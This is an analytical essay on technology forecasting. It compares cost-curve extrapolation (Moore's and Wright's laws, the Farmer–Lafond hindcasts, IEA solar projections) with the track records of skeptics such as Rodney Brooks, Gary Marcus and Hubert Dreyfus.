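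ARK Innovation's record also depends on which five years are measured. In the five years to the end of 2020, the fund multiplied its investors' money by about six and a half. In the five years to the end of 2025, it lost more than a third, while the S&P 500 nearly doubled. ARK asks to be judged over five years, and it has made one forecast for its own funds over that horizon. In December 2021, with prices already well below their peak, Wood wrote that ARK's strategies could return 30% to 40% a year over the next five years. Even at 30%, an investment would grow to 3.7 times its original value by December 2026. After four of the five years, ARK Innovation was still about a fifth below its price at the time of the forecast.

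## Choosing a baseline to beat: cost curves and simple extrapolation

An investor can buy an index fund cheaply, so a fund manager deserves credit only for beating the index. In technology forecasting, the closest equivalent to the index fund is a formula that extends the past rate of improvement. ARK used such a formula for Tesla's production costs. Researchers have tested several of these formulas on dozens of technologies, and their results are the best evidence for extrapolation.

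### Two laws of falling cost

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now use the name Moore's law for a broader claim, that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost after *t* years = *C* × e^(−*μt*)

Here *C* is the starting cost and *μ* the rate of improvement. Solar modules, for example, became about 10% cheaper each year between 1980 and 2013.

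Wright's law is older. Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, wrote in 1936 that the cost of airplanes depended on how many the industry had already built:

cost = *C* × *x*^(−*w*)

Here *x* is cumulative output, meaning the number of units made so far, and *w* measures how fast producers learn. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). If *w* is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% with every doubling, whether the doubling takes one year or twenty.

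If Moore's law is right, a government can wait for a technology to get cheap, but under Wright's law somebody has to buy the expensive early units first. Historical data rarely show which law is right because, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with *μ* = *w* × *g* if cumulative output grows at a steady rate *g*. For example, if cumulative output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls about 7% a year and both laws fit the record equally well.

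### Forecasting the past

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tests six formulas for forecasting cost on yearly cost and output data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. The formulas are Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula in which cost depends only on the current year's output, and two combinations. The paper tests them by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula only to the data before some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next. It repeats this for the possible starting years.

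Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison. This is a standard symptom of overfitting, in which a formula with too many adjustable parameters fits both the trend and the noise in the data. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and found that the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

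Kurzweil restricted his law of accelerating returns to information technologies, but Nagy and colleagues found that beer production and gas pipelines also improved exponentially, just more slowly than computers.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how wrong such forecasts usually are by applying Moore's law to 53 technologies. Costs fell by anything from 1% a year for carbon black to more than 50% for DNA sequencing. They made 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead, each based on only six years of costs. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as their theory predicted, although the squared errors were about twice as large as in its simplest version because bad years tend to follow bad years. The forecasts improved when they used more history, up to 16 years, the longest window they tested in detail. We would expect this if rates of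 improvement are fairly stable.

Farmer co-wrote both main hindcasting studies, so the evidence is less independent than it looks. But the cost data are public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

### Why the error grows with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond's model is a random walk with drift. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of the cost. Each year *y* changes by a constant rate plus a random shock:

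*y*(next year) = *y*(this year) + rate + shock

The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation *K*. A *K* of 0.15 means a typical year's change is about 15% off the trend. The forecast for *τ* years ahead is today's *y* plus *τ* times the average yearly change in *y* over the past *m* years.

This forecast can go wrong in two ways:

1. New shocks arrive every year and never cancel exactly. The variance of one shock is *K*², so *τ* independent shocks have a variance of *τK*².
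2. Past shocks distort the estimate of the rate. An average over *m* years has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies the rate by *τ*, which multiplies the variance by *τ*² and gives *τ*²*K*²/*m*.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

variance of the error = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

With yearly noise of 15%, 30 years of data and a horizon of ten years, the term in brackets is 10 + 100/30 = 13.3. Its square root is 3.65, and multiplying by 0.15 gives 0.55. Because *y* is a logarithm, an error of 0.55 means a factor of e^0.55, or about 1.7. The actual cost should therefore be within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast about two times in three. The table gives the results for other horizons.

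| Years ahead | From new shocks (*τ*) | From the estimated rate (*τ*²/30) | One-standard-deviation band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.03 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.3 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 13.3 | factor of 2.4 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | factor of 3.2 |

When a forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back, the two sources of error are equal. Beyond that, uncertainty about the rate is the larger source. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues used about six years of data on AI time horizons to forecast up to six years ahead, so their longest forecasts were close to this point.

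The band also applies to dates. If a cost falls 10% a year, an error of 0.55 in the logarithm equals about five and a half years of progress. A forecaster who says in 2026 that such a technology will reach a certain price in 2036 should say "between about 2030 and 2042". Allowing for runs of bad years, using Farmer and Lafond's estimate, raises the factor from 1.7 to about 2.1 and widens the range of dates to more than seven years either way. None of the car executives who promised driverless cars by 2020 gave a range this wide.

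### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

Both hindcasting studies ended with a forecast of solar costs, and we can now check parts of both. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12. They noted that large plants usually cost about two-thirds as much, which implies 4 cents for large plants, with a range of 2 to 8. The International Renewable Energy Agency put the world average for new large plants in 2020 at 5.7 cents, within that range but above its midpoint.

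Farmer and Lafond started from a solar module price of $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their trend implies about $0.30 for 2023. The actual price was about $0.26 in 2020 dollars, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026). Farmer and Lafond also gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, an outcome that now looks very unlikely.

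The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, did much worse at forecasting the growth of solar power. Its yearly *World Energy Outlook* is among the most influential publications on energy. Auke Hoekstra, a Dutch researcher, became known for a chart that plots each edition's projection against actual installations. According to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest data, but each time projected that yearly installations would stay level.

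| IEA publication | Projection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook, 2010 | 180 GW of solar in place in 2024 | Reached in January 2015; about ten times as much by the end of 2024 |
| Outlook, 2018, main scenario | Yearly additions fall to 90 GW by 2035 | About 600 GW added in 2024 |
| Five-year forecast, 2019 | About 700 GW added from 2019 to 2024 | More than 1,200 GW added |
| Forecast, 2026 | 3,600 GW added from 2026 to 2031 | Not yet due |

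The first row comes from an Energy Watch Group count reported in pv magazine's *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth*. The second comes from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The actual 2024 totals are from the industry association SolarPower Europe and the International Renewable Energy Agency.

Projecting level installations amounts to forecasting "no change". A forecaster who does this and updates the starting point each year will be only slightly wrong about next year but badly wrong about the next decade. A study of every Outlook from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarized, found that the IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Demand changes slowly, so "no change" is a decent forecast for it. Hostility to solar power doesn't explain the IEA's solar errors, since Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated*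 shows that Greenpeace also projected too little.

The agency defends its scenarios by saying they are not forecasts. A scenario shows what would follow if governments kept to a given set of policies, and Carbon Brief reports that the 2025 Outlook warns against treating any of its scenarios as a forecast. This defence is partly fair, because many governments did strengthen their support for solar power. But the IEA called its 2019 five-year outlook a forecast, as PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* pointed out, and that was too low as well. Climate researchers also often use the agency's scenarios to calibrate their own, so the errors spread to their work even if the agency's scenarios are not forecasts.

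The IEA's latest forecast is harder to dismiss. *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) implies additions of about 600 GW a year, roughly the 2024 level. The IEA is again forecasting no change in annual additions, but it may be right this time, because *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* (Industrial Info Resources) reports that additions of renewable power have fallen this year.

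### Extrapolating growth instead of cost

Extrapolators of solar deployment also made large errors, but theirs were overestimates. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar energy kept growing by 42.5% a year, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They called this only an extrapolation and gave it no error band. The trend implied a share of roughly 5% in 2023, but the actual share was about 2%.

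In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) compared several methods by using each to project, from data up to 2015, the share of the world's electricity that solar and wind would supply in 2023.

| Method | Solar | Onshore wind |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 12% | 13% |
| S-curve | 1.5% | 5% |
| Their own model | 4.8% | 7.8% |
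| **Actual** | **5.3%** | **7%** |

The exponential curve gave more than twice the actual figure for solar, and the S-curve gave less than a third of it. The S-curve leveled off too soon, as such fits usually do. Jakhmola and colleagues' model learns from countries that adopted solar and wind early. In many of those countries, growth sped up at first and then continued at a fairly steady pace, with occasional bursts after policy changes. The model's advantage is probably somewhat overstated, because they built it after 2023 and picked the version that did best on past data. Its central projection for solar is 12.3% of electricity in 2030 and about 20% in 2040.

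Costs are easier to extrapolate than deployment because they have no obvious limit. Market share cannot pass 100%, and long before that a new power source runs into crowded grids, local opposition and a shortage of good sites. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow.

The slowdown will also make forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law diverge for the first time. Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast for solar electricity in 2050 is about $8 per megawatt-hour under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law, assuming a plausible slowdown in output growth. They consider the gap small compared with the uncertainty of either forecast.

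### Formulas against experts

The fairest way to compare extrapolation with expert judgement is to test both on the same targets. Meng, Way and colleagues did this for six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021). They took forecasts from structured interviews, in which specialists gave a range of likely costs, and forecasts from four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted only to data available at the time. They then compared both sets with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years after the forecasts.

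The formulas forecast costs better than the experts did. Their ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. The experts were also overconfident, since their ranges were usually too narrow.

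Experts and formulas were both too pessimistic about five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think that new policies and markets changed the whole energy sector faster than could have been predicted from past data. The same policies helped several of the technologies at once, so the six results are not independent tests. Meng and colleagues caution against concluding that formulas always beat experts.

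Experts can also be too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They suggest that experts can be swayed by one another or by a stake in the result.

Fye, Mullins and two colleagues compared a wider range of technology forecasts in 2013. Of the nine features they checked, including the forecast's source and the type of technology, only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts more accurate than long-range ones. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at all. The researchers concluded that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods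 are better at predicting when.

That division of labor makes sense, but it may partly reflect the choice of subjects. People make quantitative forecasts about technologies that already have a measured trend, which are easier to forecast, while experts get the questions that have no data. In a recent tournament where both answered the same questions, simple algorithms also matched individual forecasters.

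### Technologies without a usable trend

A new technology has no cost history to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that uses the cost histories of older technologies instead. Experts rate how complex the new design is and how much builders must adapt it to each site, and researchers then look up how fast costs fell for older technologies with similar ratings. This avoids asking experts to guess future costs, which they do badly. In a test on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the method's ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

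Even when there is some data on a young technology, the forecast depends on choices that the data cannot settle. *The structure of technological learning* looked at machines that make hydrogen from water. Even with the same rate of learning, the projected cost changed substantially depending on whether all makers were assumed to learn from one another or each country was assumed to learn separately.

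Some technologies have long records and still don't get cheaper, and nuclear power is the standard example. The cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants doubled or tripled after the 1950s, while solar modules became more than 2,000 times cheaper. But an engineer in 1960 could reasonably have expected nuclear power to follow Wright's law, as airplanes had.

Farmer and Lafond left nuclear power out of their results, so it does not count against the extrapolators there. They began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record, which left only four of the ten energy technologies in the data. They did this openly, since their subject was technologies that improve, and some of the 13, such as crude oil and corn, are hardly technologies in the usual sense. But a forecaster at the start of the record would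 not have known which ones to drop. Farmer and Lafond checked whether their choice of data mattered by removing half of the remaining 53 at random, which does not test the effect of leaving out the 13.

Some selection also happened earlier, because Nagy and colleagues included only products with at least ten years of unbroken data on cost and output. That rule excludes products that failed sooner. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. Much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it ends just before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the industry's main raw material. The hindcasts therefore show how well extrapolation works for products that succeeded, mostly in one industry during good decades. Their error bands are probably too narrow for a technology chosen before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

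A good trend can also stop. The clock speed of ordinary desktop processors rose from 200 megahertz in late 1995 to 3 gigahertz in late 2002, a 15-fold increase. At that pace it would have reached 45 gigahertz in late 2009, but it was still below 4, because faster chips produced more heat than a desktop computer could get rid of. Transistor counts kept rising. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test in which Moore's law, fitted to transistor counts up to 2014, gave ranges that contained every later count up to 2018. In 2002 a forecaster could have extrapolated either measure, and both had excellent records.

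A trend can also end more gradually, as in wind power. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, have stayed about the same. Baumgärtner and Farmer think this is because larger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total, so the total falls more slowly. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and never to fall much below $35. Solar installation, by contrast, has become cheaper as fast as the panels themselves.

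Trends occasionally speed up. *From Sputnik to Starship* found that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit follows Wright's law closely, but has fallen by more per doubling since about 2010. A forecast based on the longer record would have been too cautious.

### Flattening the trend

Since trends sometimes stop and rarely reverse, a forecaster can hedge by assuming that each year's change will be a little smaller than the last. This is a damped trend. If the current change is *b* per year, the total change after *h* years is

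*b* × (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*^*h*)

where *φ* is a number slightly below 1. With *φ* = 0.9, ten years of change add up to 5.9 years' worth at the current pace, and the total never exceeds nine years' worth, however far ahead the forecast goes.

The best evidence for damping comes from competitions that the Greek statistician Spyros Makridakis has organized since the early 1980s, in which many methods forecast the same data. The fourth, in 2018, used 100,000 series, mostly from business and economics. A standard method that extended the latest trend in a straight line had an average error of about 13.8%, compared with 13.1% for a similar method that assumed no trend and 12.7% for a damped version of the first method. The differences are modest, but they come from a very large number of series.

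It is less clear that damping helps with technology costs. The competition's forecasts went at most six years ahead, and business data rarely have trends as steady as that of solar module costs. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, which is a reason to damp. But the bias was statistically detectable only beyond 11 years, where they had few technologies left to test. Meng and colleagues found the opposite in energy, where progress was faster than forecast.

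Damping can make a forecast less accurate, as it does for solar modules. Starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013, a damped trend with *φ* = 0.9 gives about $0.46 for 2023 and the plain trend gives $0.30, while the actual figure was about $0.26. A reasonable baseline for a technology with decades of cost data is therefore the plain trend for about ten years, with a wide band around it, and some flattening after that. The flattening should start much sooner for a technology with only a few years of data, or for a share of a market that must eventually fill up.

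## Marking the skeptics by the same rules

An extrapolator's forecasts can be scored against a simple trend line. Skeptics mostly forecast events, such as whether a company will deliver what it has announced, and the comparable baseline is to predict "no" every time. When most announcements fail, a doubter can be right most of the time without knowing anything about the technology.

### How to score a "no"

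Suppose companies make ten announcements and one comes true on time. A believer expects all ten to come true, and a doubter expects none to. The baseline gives each a 10% chance, because one announcement in ten usually comes true. An expert has worked out that eight are hopeless and gives the other two a 50% chance each, and one of those two succeeds.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Brier score | Skill score |
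|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 100% for all ten | 0.90 | −9.0 |
| Doubter | 0% for all ten | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Baseline | 10% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 |
| Expert | 0% for eight, 50% for two | 0.05 | 0.44 |

The doubter was right nine times out of ten and the believer only once, but the doubter still did slightly worse than the baseline because a forecast of 0% was too confident. If the ten outcomes are independent, there is about a 35% chance that all ten announcements fail and the doubter gets a perfect record by luck.

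Many skeptics give a date, as in "not before 2030". That kind of prediction can fail only by being too cautious. If the event happens in 2031 or in 2131, the skeptic was right either way. A fair score has to charge something for a date that is much too early and a lot more for a date that is too late. One way is to read "not before year *d*" as "there is only a 10% chance that this happens before *d*". If the event then happens in year *x*, the penalty is

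0.1 × (*x* − *d*) when *x* is after *d*, and 0.9 × (*d* − *x*) when *x* is before *d*.

This scoring rule, which statisticians call the pinball loss, gives a penalty of 0.1 for each year the event comes after the named date and 0.9 for each year it comes before. An event that arrives eight years after the date adds 0.8, and one that arrives eight years before it adds 7.2. Because of this nine-to-one ratio, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by naming the date they believe has a 10% chance of coming after the event. The 10% is an assumption, because skeptics who give dates rarely give probabilities.

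### Rodney Brooks's list

Brooks published a long list of predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, and promised to review it every year until 1 January 2050, when he will be 95. He has kept the original wording and dates and reports his misses, which is more than almost any extrapolator has done.

In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) started from the view that people underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He was also reacting to hype. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) recalled that people believed truck-driving jobs were about to disappear and a safe haven on Mars was about to be built. His list therefore leans toward things that companies had promised too early, and predictions that such things won't happen on time tend to be right.

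The tables that Brooks reposted in July 2026 contain 53 dates. He attached "no earlier than" to 36 of them and "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050, to another six. Only the other 11 predict that something will happen by a certain year. Nearly four-fifths of his dates can therefore be wrong only if something happens sooner than he said.

| Prediction from 2018 | Date | What has happened | Mark |
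|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo in 14 cities in September 2026 | Almost certainly right |
| A robot that physically helps old people with several tasks | Not before 2028 | None in use | Almost certainly right |
| Cargo lands on Mars for people to use later | Not before 2026 | None launched | Right, but far too early |
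| A driverless taxi with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major city | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco comes close | Disputed |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models | Disputed |
| A second US company launches people into orbit | By 2022 | June 2024 | Missed |
| Tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week | 2022 to 2026 | Both companies have paused | Missed |

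In 2018, people complained that Brooks's electric-car prediction was too pessimistic, but he now thinks it was far too optimistic. Electric cars' highest quarterly share of sales so far, 10.5%, came in 2025 just before a federal tax credit ended, as Brooks explained in January. By then the trend already supported his prediction. Electric cars rose from 5.3% of sales in early 2022 to 8.1% in late 2023, and the same percentage growth rate would have brought them to 30% around 2029.

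Brooks is better qualified than most to judge home robots, since a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could handle the steps and clutter of an ordinary American home, and in July 2026 he still knew of none. He also had not seen a robot that could reliably help an old person into bed or carry a parcel from a van to the front door. But Brooks himself decides what counts as a demonstration. He excludes small four-legged robots as unsafe around children, and he calls the videos of humanoid robots "theater" because companies film them in tidy sets with wide walkways.

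### The taxi that came early

Brooks's marking matters most for his prediction about free choice of pick-up. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. Around then he added a category to his marking scheme, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what people had expected. He says he put the taxi there because remote staff help the cars and the cars do not really go wherever the passenger wants.

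His first reason conflicts with his decision in July 2026 to count services with remote helpers toward the 50-city prediction. That decision didn't make the prediction wrong, because no company is near 50 cities. If he applied the same rule to the rest of the list, he could no longer use remote help to defend the taxi prediction. His prediction that no driverless taxi service of any kind would open in a major city before 2021 would also be in doubt, because Waymo opened to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020.

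His second reason is better, because the prediction was specifically about arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) described a ride that ended somewhere other than his house, after more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. If we accept that objection, the prediction is still open and Waymo has about five years to fix the problem. If we reject it, the pinball penalty is 7.2, the same as the total for nine correct predictions, each dated eight years too early.

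On Hacker News, a commenter under calvinfo's post *2026 Predictions Scorecard* also accused Brooks of "rules lawyering" and pointed out that Waymo had reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024. That figure measures how often a person had to take over. Hubbard's figures show that cars need advice far more often, but by either measure they drive themselves nearly all the time.

Brooks predicted that no American could simply buy a flying car before 2036, and the same question may come up before then. In July he reported that a company had sold six single-seat electric aircraft for $4 million each. He doesn't count them because they have no wheels and can't drive on a road. In 2018 people did take "flying car" to mean a vehicle that could also drive on a road, so he has a point, but he didn't write that into the prediction.

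### What Brooks left out, and what he called early

Brooks's list omits one of the fastest-growing technologies of the period, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. It had launched 46 times when he wrote, and launches then grew by about 38% a year for eight years. He did make predictions about the company's next rocket, which its chief executive was promoting heavily. He calls the Falcon 9's growth his biggest surprise. The omission doesn't lower his score, but a skeptic who had listed every promising technology, hyped or not, would have had to take a position on the Falcon 9.

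He also nearly predicted that Bitcoin, then above $12,000, would fall to $200, but he sensibly dropped the idea because he had no expertise in the subject. Bitcoin later passed $100,000.

Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published papers on it. Deep learning is the method of training neural networks with many layers. He now counts the prediction as a hit because language models took off in 2023 and the key paper behind them dates from 2017, though he admits that he did not foresee language models and was lucky with the year. The bigger problem is that language models are a form of deep learning, not a successor to it. Brooks himself explains that they run on the same kind of network with more layers. A year before marking this prediction, he had thought the successor might be neurosymbolic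 AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

In July 2026 he settled seven predictions before their dates, six as correct and one, on weekly tourist flights to the edge of space, as too optimistic. His reasons are mostly good. For instance, he had said that no city would ban human drivers from its center before 2027, and none has come close. But settling a prediction early is itself a forecast, and another forecast he made this year went badly. In January he wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never happened. Tesla put the Cybercab into service in September, though on a small scale.

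Brooks's newer predictions will be harder to mark. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he says that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but nobody has defined what level of dexterity counts as pathetic.

### Does Brooks beat "no change"?

A "not before" prediction is equivalent to predicting no change until its date arrives, so the 42 of Brooks's 53 dates that take this form show skill only if they are close to the truth, and many were not. He doubled SpaceX's estimate of the time needed to land cargo on Mars and was still much too early.

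His 11 firm deadlines are a better test. Two are not yet due, and three concern the mood of researchers and the press, such as stories that the era of deep learning was over. Of the other six, two were hits, since private companies flew people to the edge of space in 2018 and into orbit in 2020, and two were clear misses. The remaining two are the successor to deep learning and a conversational agent with long-term memory, due in 2025. Brooks marks the agent as a miss because the models have no real memory of earlier conversations. But OpenAI had extended ChatGPT's memory to all of a user's past chats by then, so a lenient marker would count it as a hit. On the four clear cases, a forecast of "no change" would have been right where Brooks was wrong and wrong where he was right, so it would also have scored two out of four.

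Brooks did far better than the executives he was answering, and anyone deciding in 2018 whether to train as a truck driver would have been right to listen to him. His theory of why things are slow is less secure. He thinks research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, software usually takes another 20 or more to spread, and a technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. For example, Linux, the free operating system, began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. But ChatGPT went from launch to about 800 million weekly users in under three years. Brooks could rightly answer that using a chatbot is easier than rebuilding a business around it. When a reader asked whether the cycles might be getting shorter, he replied that people always think their own time is different. That is a good reason to start from the historical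 average, but not a way to recognize an exception.

### Gary Marcus and the wall

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, became the best-known skeptic of deep learning with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), a Nautilus essay. He argued that deep learning recognizes patterns, so it works where rough answers will do and fails on unusual cases. He cited a Tesla that did not recognize a person holding up a stop sign. OpenAI researchers had found that models predict text better as they grow and train on more data, and many people expected such scaling to lead to real intelligence. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He also said that these "scaling laws" were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law arguably had, and that early signs suggested bigger models were more fluent but no more truthful.

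His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the kind of explicit rules that ordinary software uses. He cited a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack, in which a rule-based program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

| Claim | Made | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling may be near diminishing returns | 2022 | Progress has sped up, partly through new training methods |
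| GPT-3 can't combine facts from simple web searches | 2022 | Newer models do this routinely |
| Someone's death will be linked to a chatbot | 2022 | Happened in 2023 |
| Models will go on making things up | 2022 | Still true |
| No company will have much of a technical moat, and prices will fall | 2023 | Prices have fallen and OpenAI has lost its clear lead |
| Generative AI may be a financial dud | 2023 | Valuations soared for three years, then fell in autumn 2026 |

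The specific failures Gary Marcus collected have mostly disappeared. In one example from his essay, GPT-3 concluded that someone who drank cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it would die. The blogger Scott Alexander noted that later versions quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. He also put some of the same questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right to GPT-3's 63%, according to *Gary Marcus*, a page compiling his posts. Marcus's general complaint has lasted much longer. Models still confidently state falsehoods (known as hallucination), and companies still have to check the models' work. Marcus was right about the type of error models make, but he predicted poorly which tasks they would remain unable to do.

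Marcus most wants credit for his claim about scaling. He told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. But the essay also said that deep learning might "already be running into scaling limits", and since then the tasks that models can complete have grown from minutes of skilled work to more than a day. Much of that growth came from training models to reason step by step, so Marcus can fairly say that size alone did not produce it. But those models are still neural networks, and anyone who took the essay's title as a forecast would have badly misjudged the next four years. One critic wrote in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that scaling will run out at some point, "but it clearly hasn't yet".

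### Sixteen out of seventeen

Marcus publishes lists of predictions and marks them himself. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven of his predictions for 2024 to be more or less right. One was that there would be no massive advance, which he tied to the release of GPT-5. GPT-5 did not appear that year. In January 2024, traders on a prediction market had put the chance that it would at 76%, so he did better than they did on this prediction. But OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September, and a reader who took "no massive advance" literally could mark the prediction wrong.

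Marcus's list for 2025 has 17 predictions made with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he gave himself 16 out of 17 on the first group. At least 14 of the 17 were predictions that something would continue or would not happen, such as that hallucinations and copyright lawsuits would continue, AGI would not arrive, and AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Someone who had simply predicted that 2025 would be like 2024 would have scored about as well. Marcus was arguing against Musk, who had said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus was plainly right about that, but being more accurate than Musk's dates is a low standard.

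The two low-confidence predictions were riskier, and both arguably came true. He thought 2025 might bring a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part, and in November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model to attack about 30 organizations. He also thought there might be no leap that people generally agreed deserved the name GPT-5. OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 that August, but many users found it underwhelming.

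Marcus's worst predictions have been about investment. He conceded at the end of 2024 that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round. He then said that valuations could well start to fall in 2025, and at the end of that year he said that people would remember it as the peak of the bubble. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argued on 13 November that the fall had come, with shares in the chipmaker Nvidia down 29% in six months and Anthropic hoping for a stock-market valuation nearer $1.5 trillion than $2 trillion. He admitted that the boom had lasted much longer than he expected. Even the lower figure is about eight times Anthropic's valuation in September 2025, so 2025 was not the peak. Xinhua reported on 17 November that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion.

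The widest attempt to mark Marcus is *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026), which used Claude and ChatGPT to extract 2,218 testable claims from 474 newsletter posts and compare them with the evidence as of March 2026. Marcus did best when he pointed to specific technical failures. The list is much fuller than the one he has marked himself, and it isn't limited to famous quotes. But many of the claims describe existing failures rather than forecast anything, and the analysis gives no baseline.

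A sharper test is a list of ten tasks for AI to complete by the end of 2027, which Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on at the end of 2024. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote in September that the number solved still looked to be approximately zero. That is doubtful for at least one task, which is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI systems now do this for substantial results, but the task specifies "arbitrary" proofs, so Marcus can still argue for now that it is unsolved.

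### Hubert Dreyfus and the tree

The argument between Marcus and the AI companies goes back more than sixty years. In 1957 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, asked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to assess the field, and he wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

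Dreyfus observed that AI projects kept making quick progress on simple cases and then stalling, which he compared to climbing a tree and reporting progress toward the moon. He thought they stalled because AI programs of the time consisted of rules, while people rely on a background of bodily skill and shared habits that nobody can write down as rules. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that this background lets a chess master notice the important part of the board without checking every move, and lets a listener use the situation to settle what an ambiguous word means.

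Simon's chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late. A forecast of "no change" would also have beaten Simon's, but Dreyfus named the approach that would fail and explained why. Few skeptics' forecasts have held up so well against so much investment. In the 1980s governments and companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules, and most of that market had collapsed by the early 1990s.

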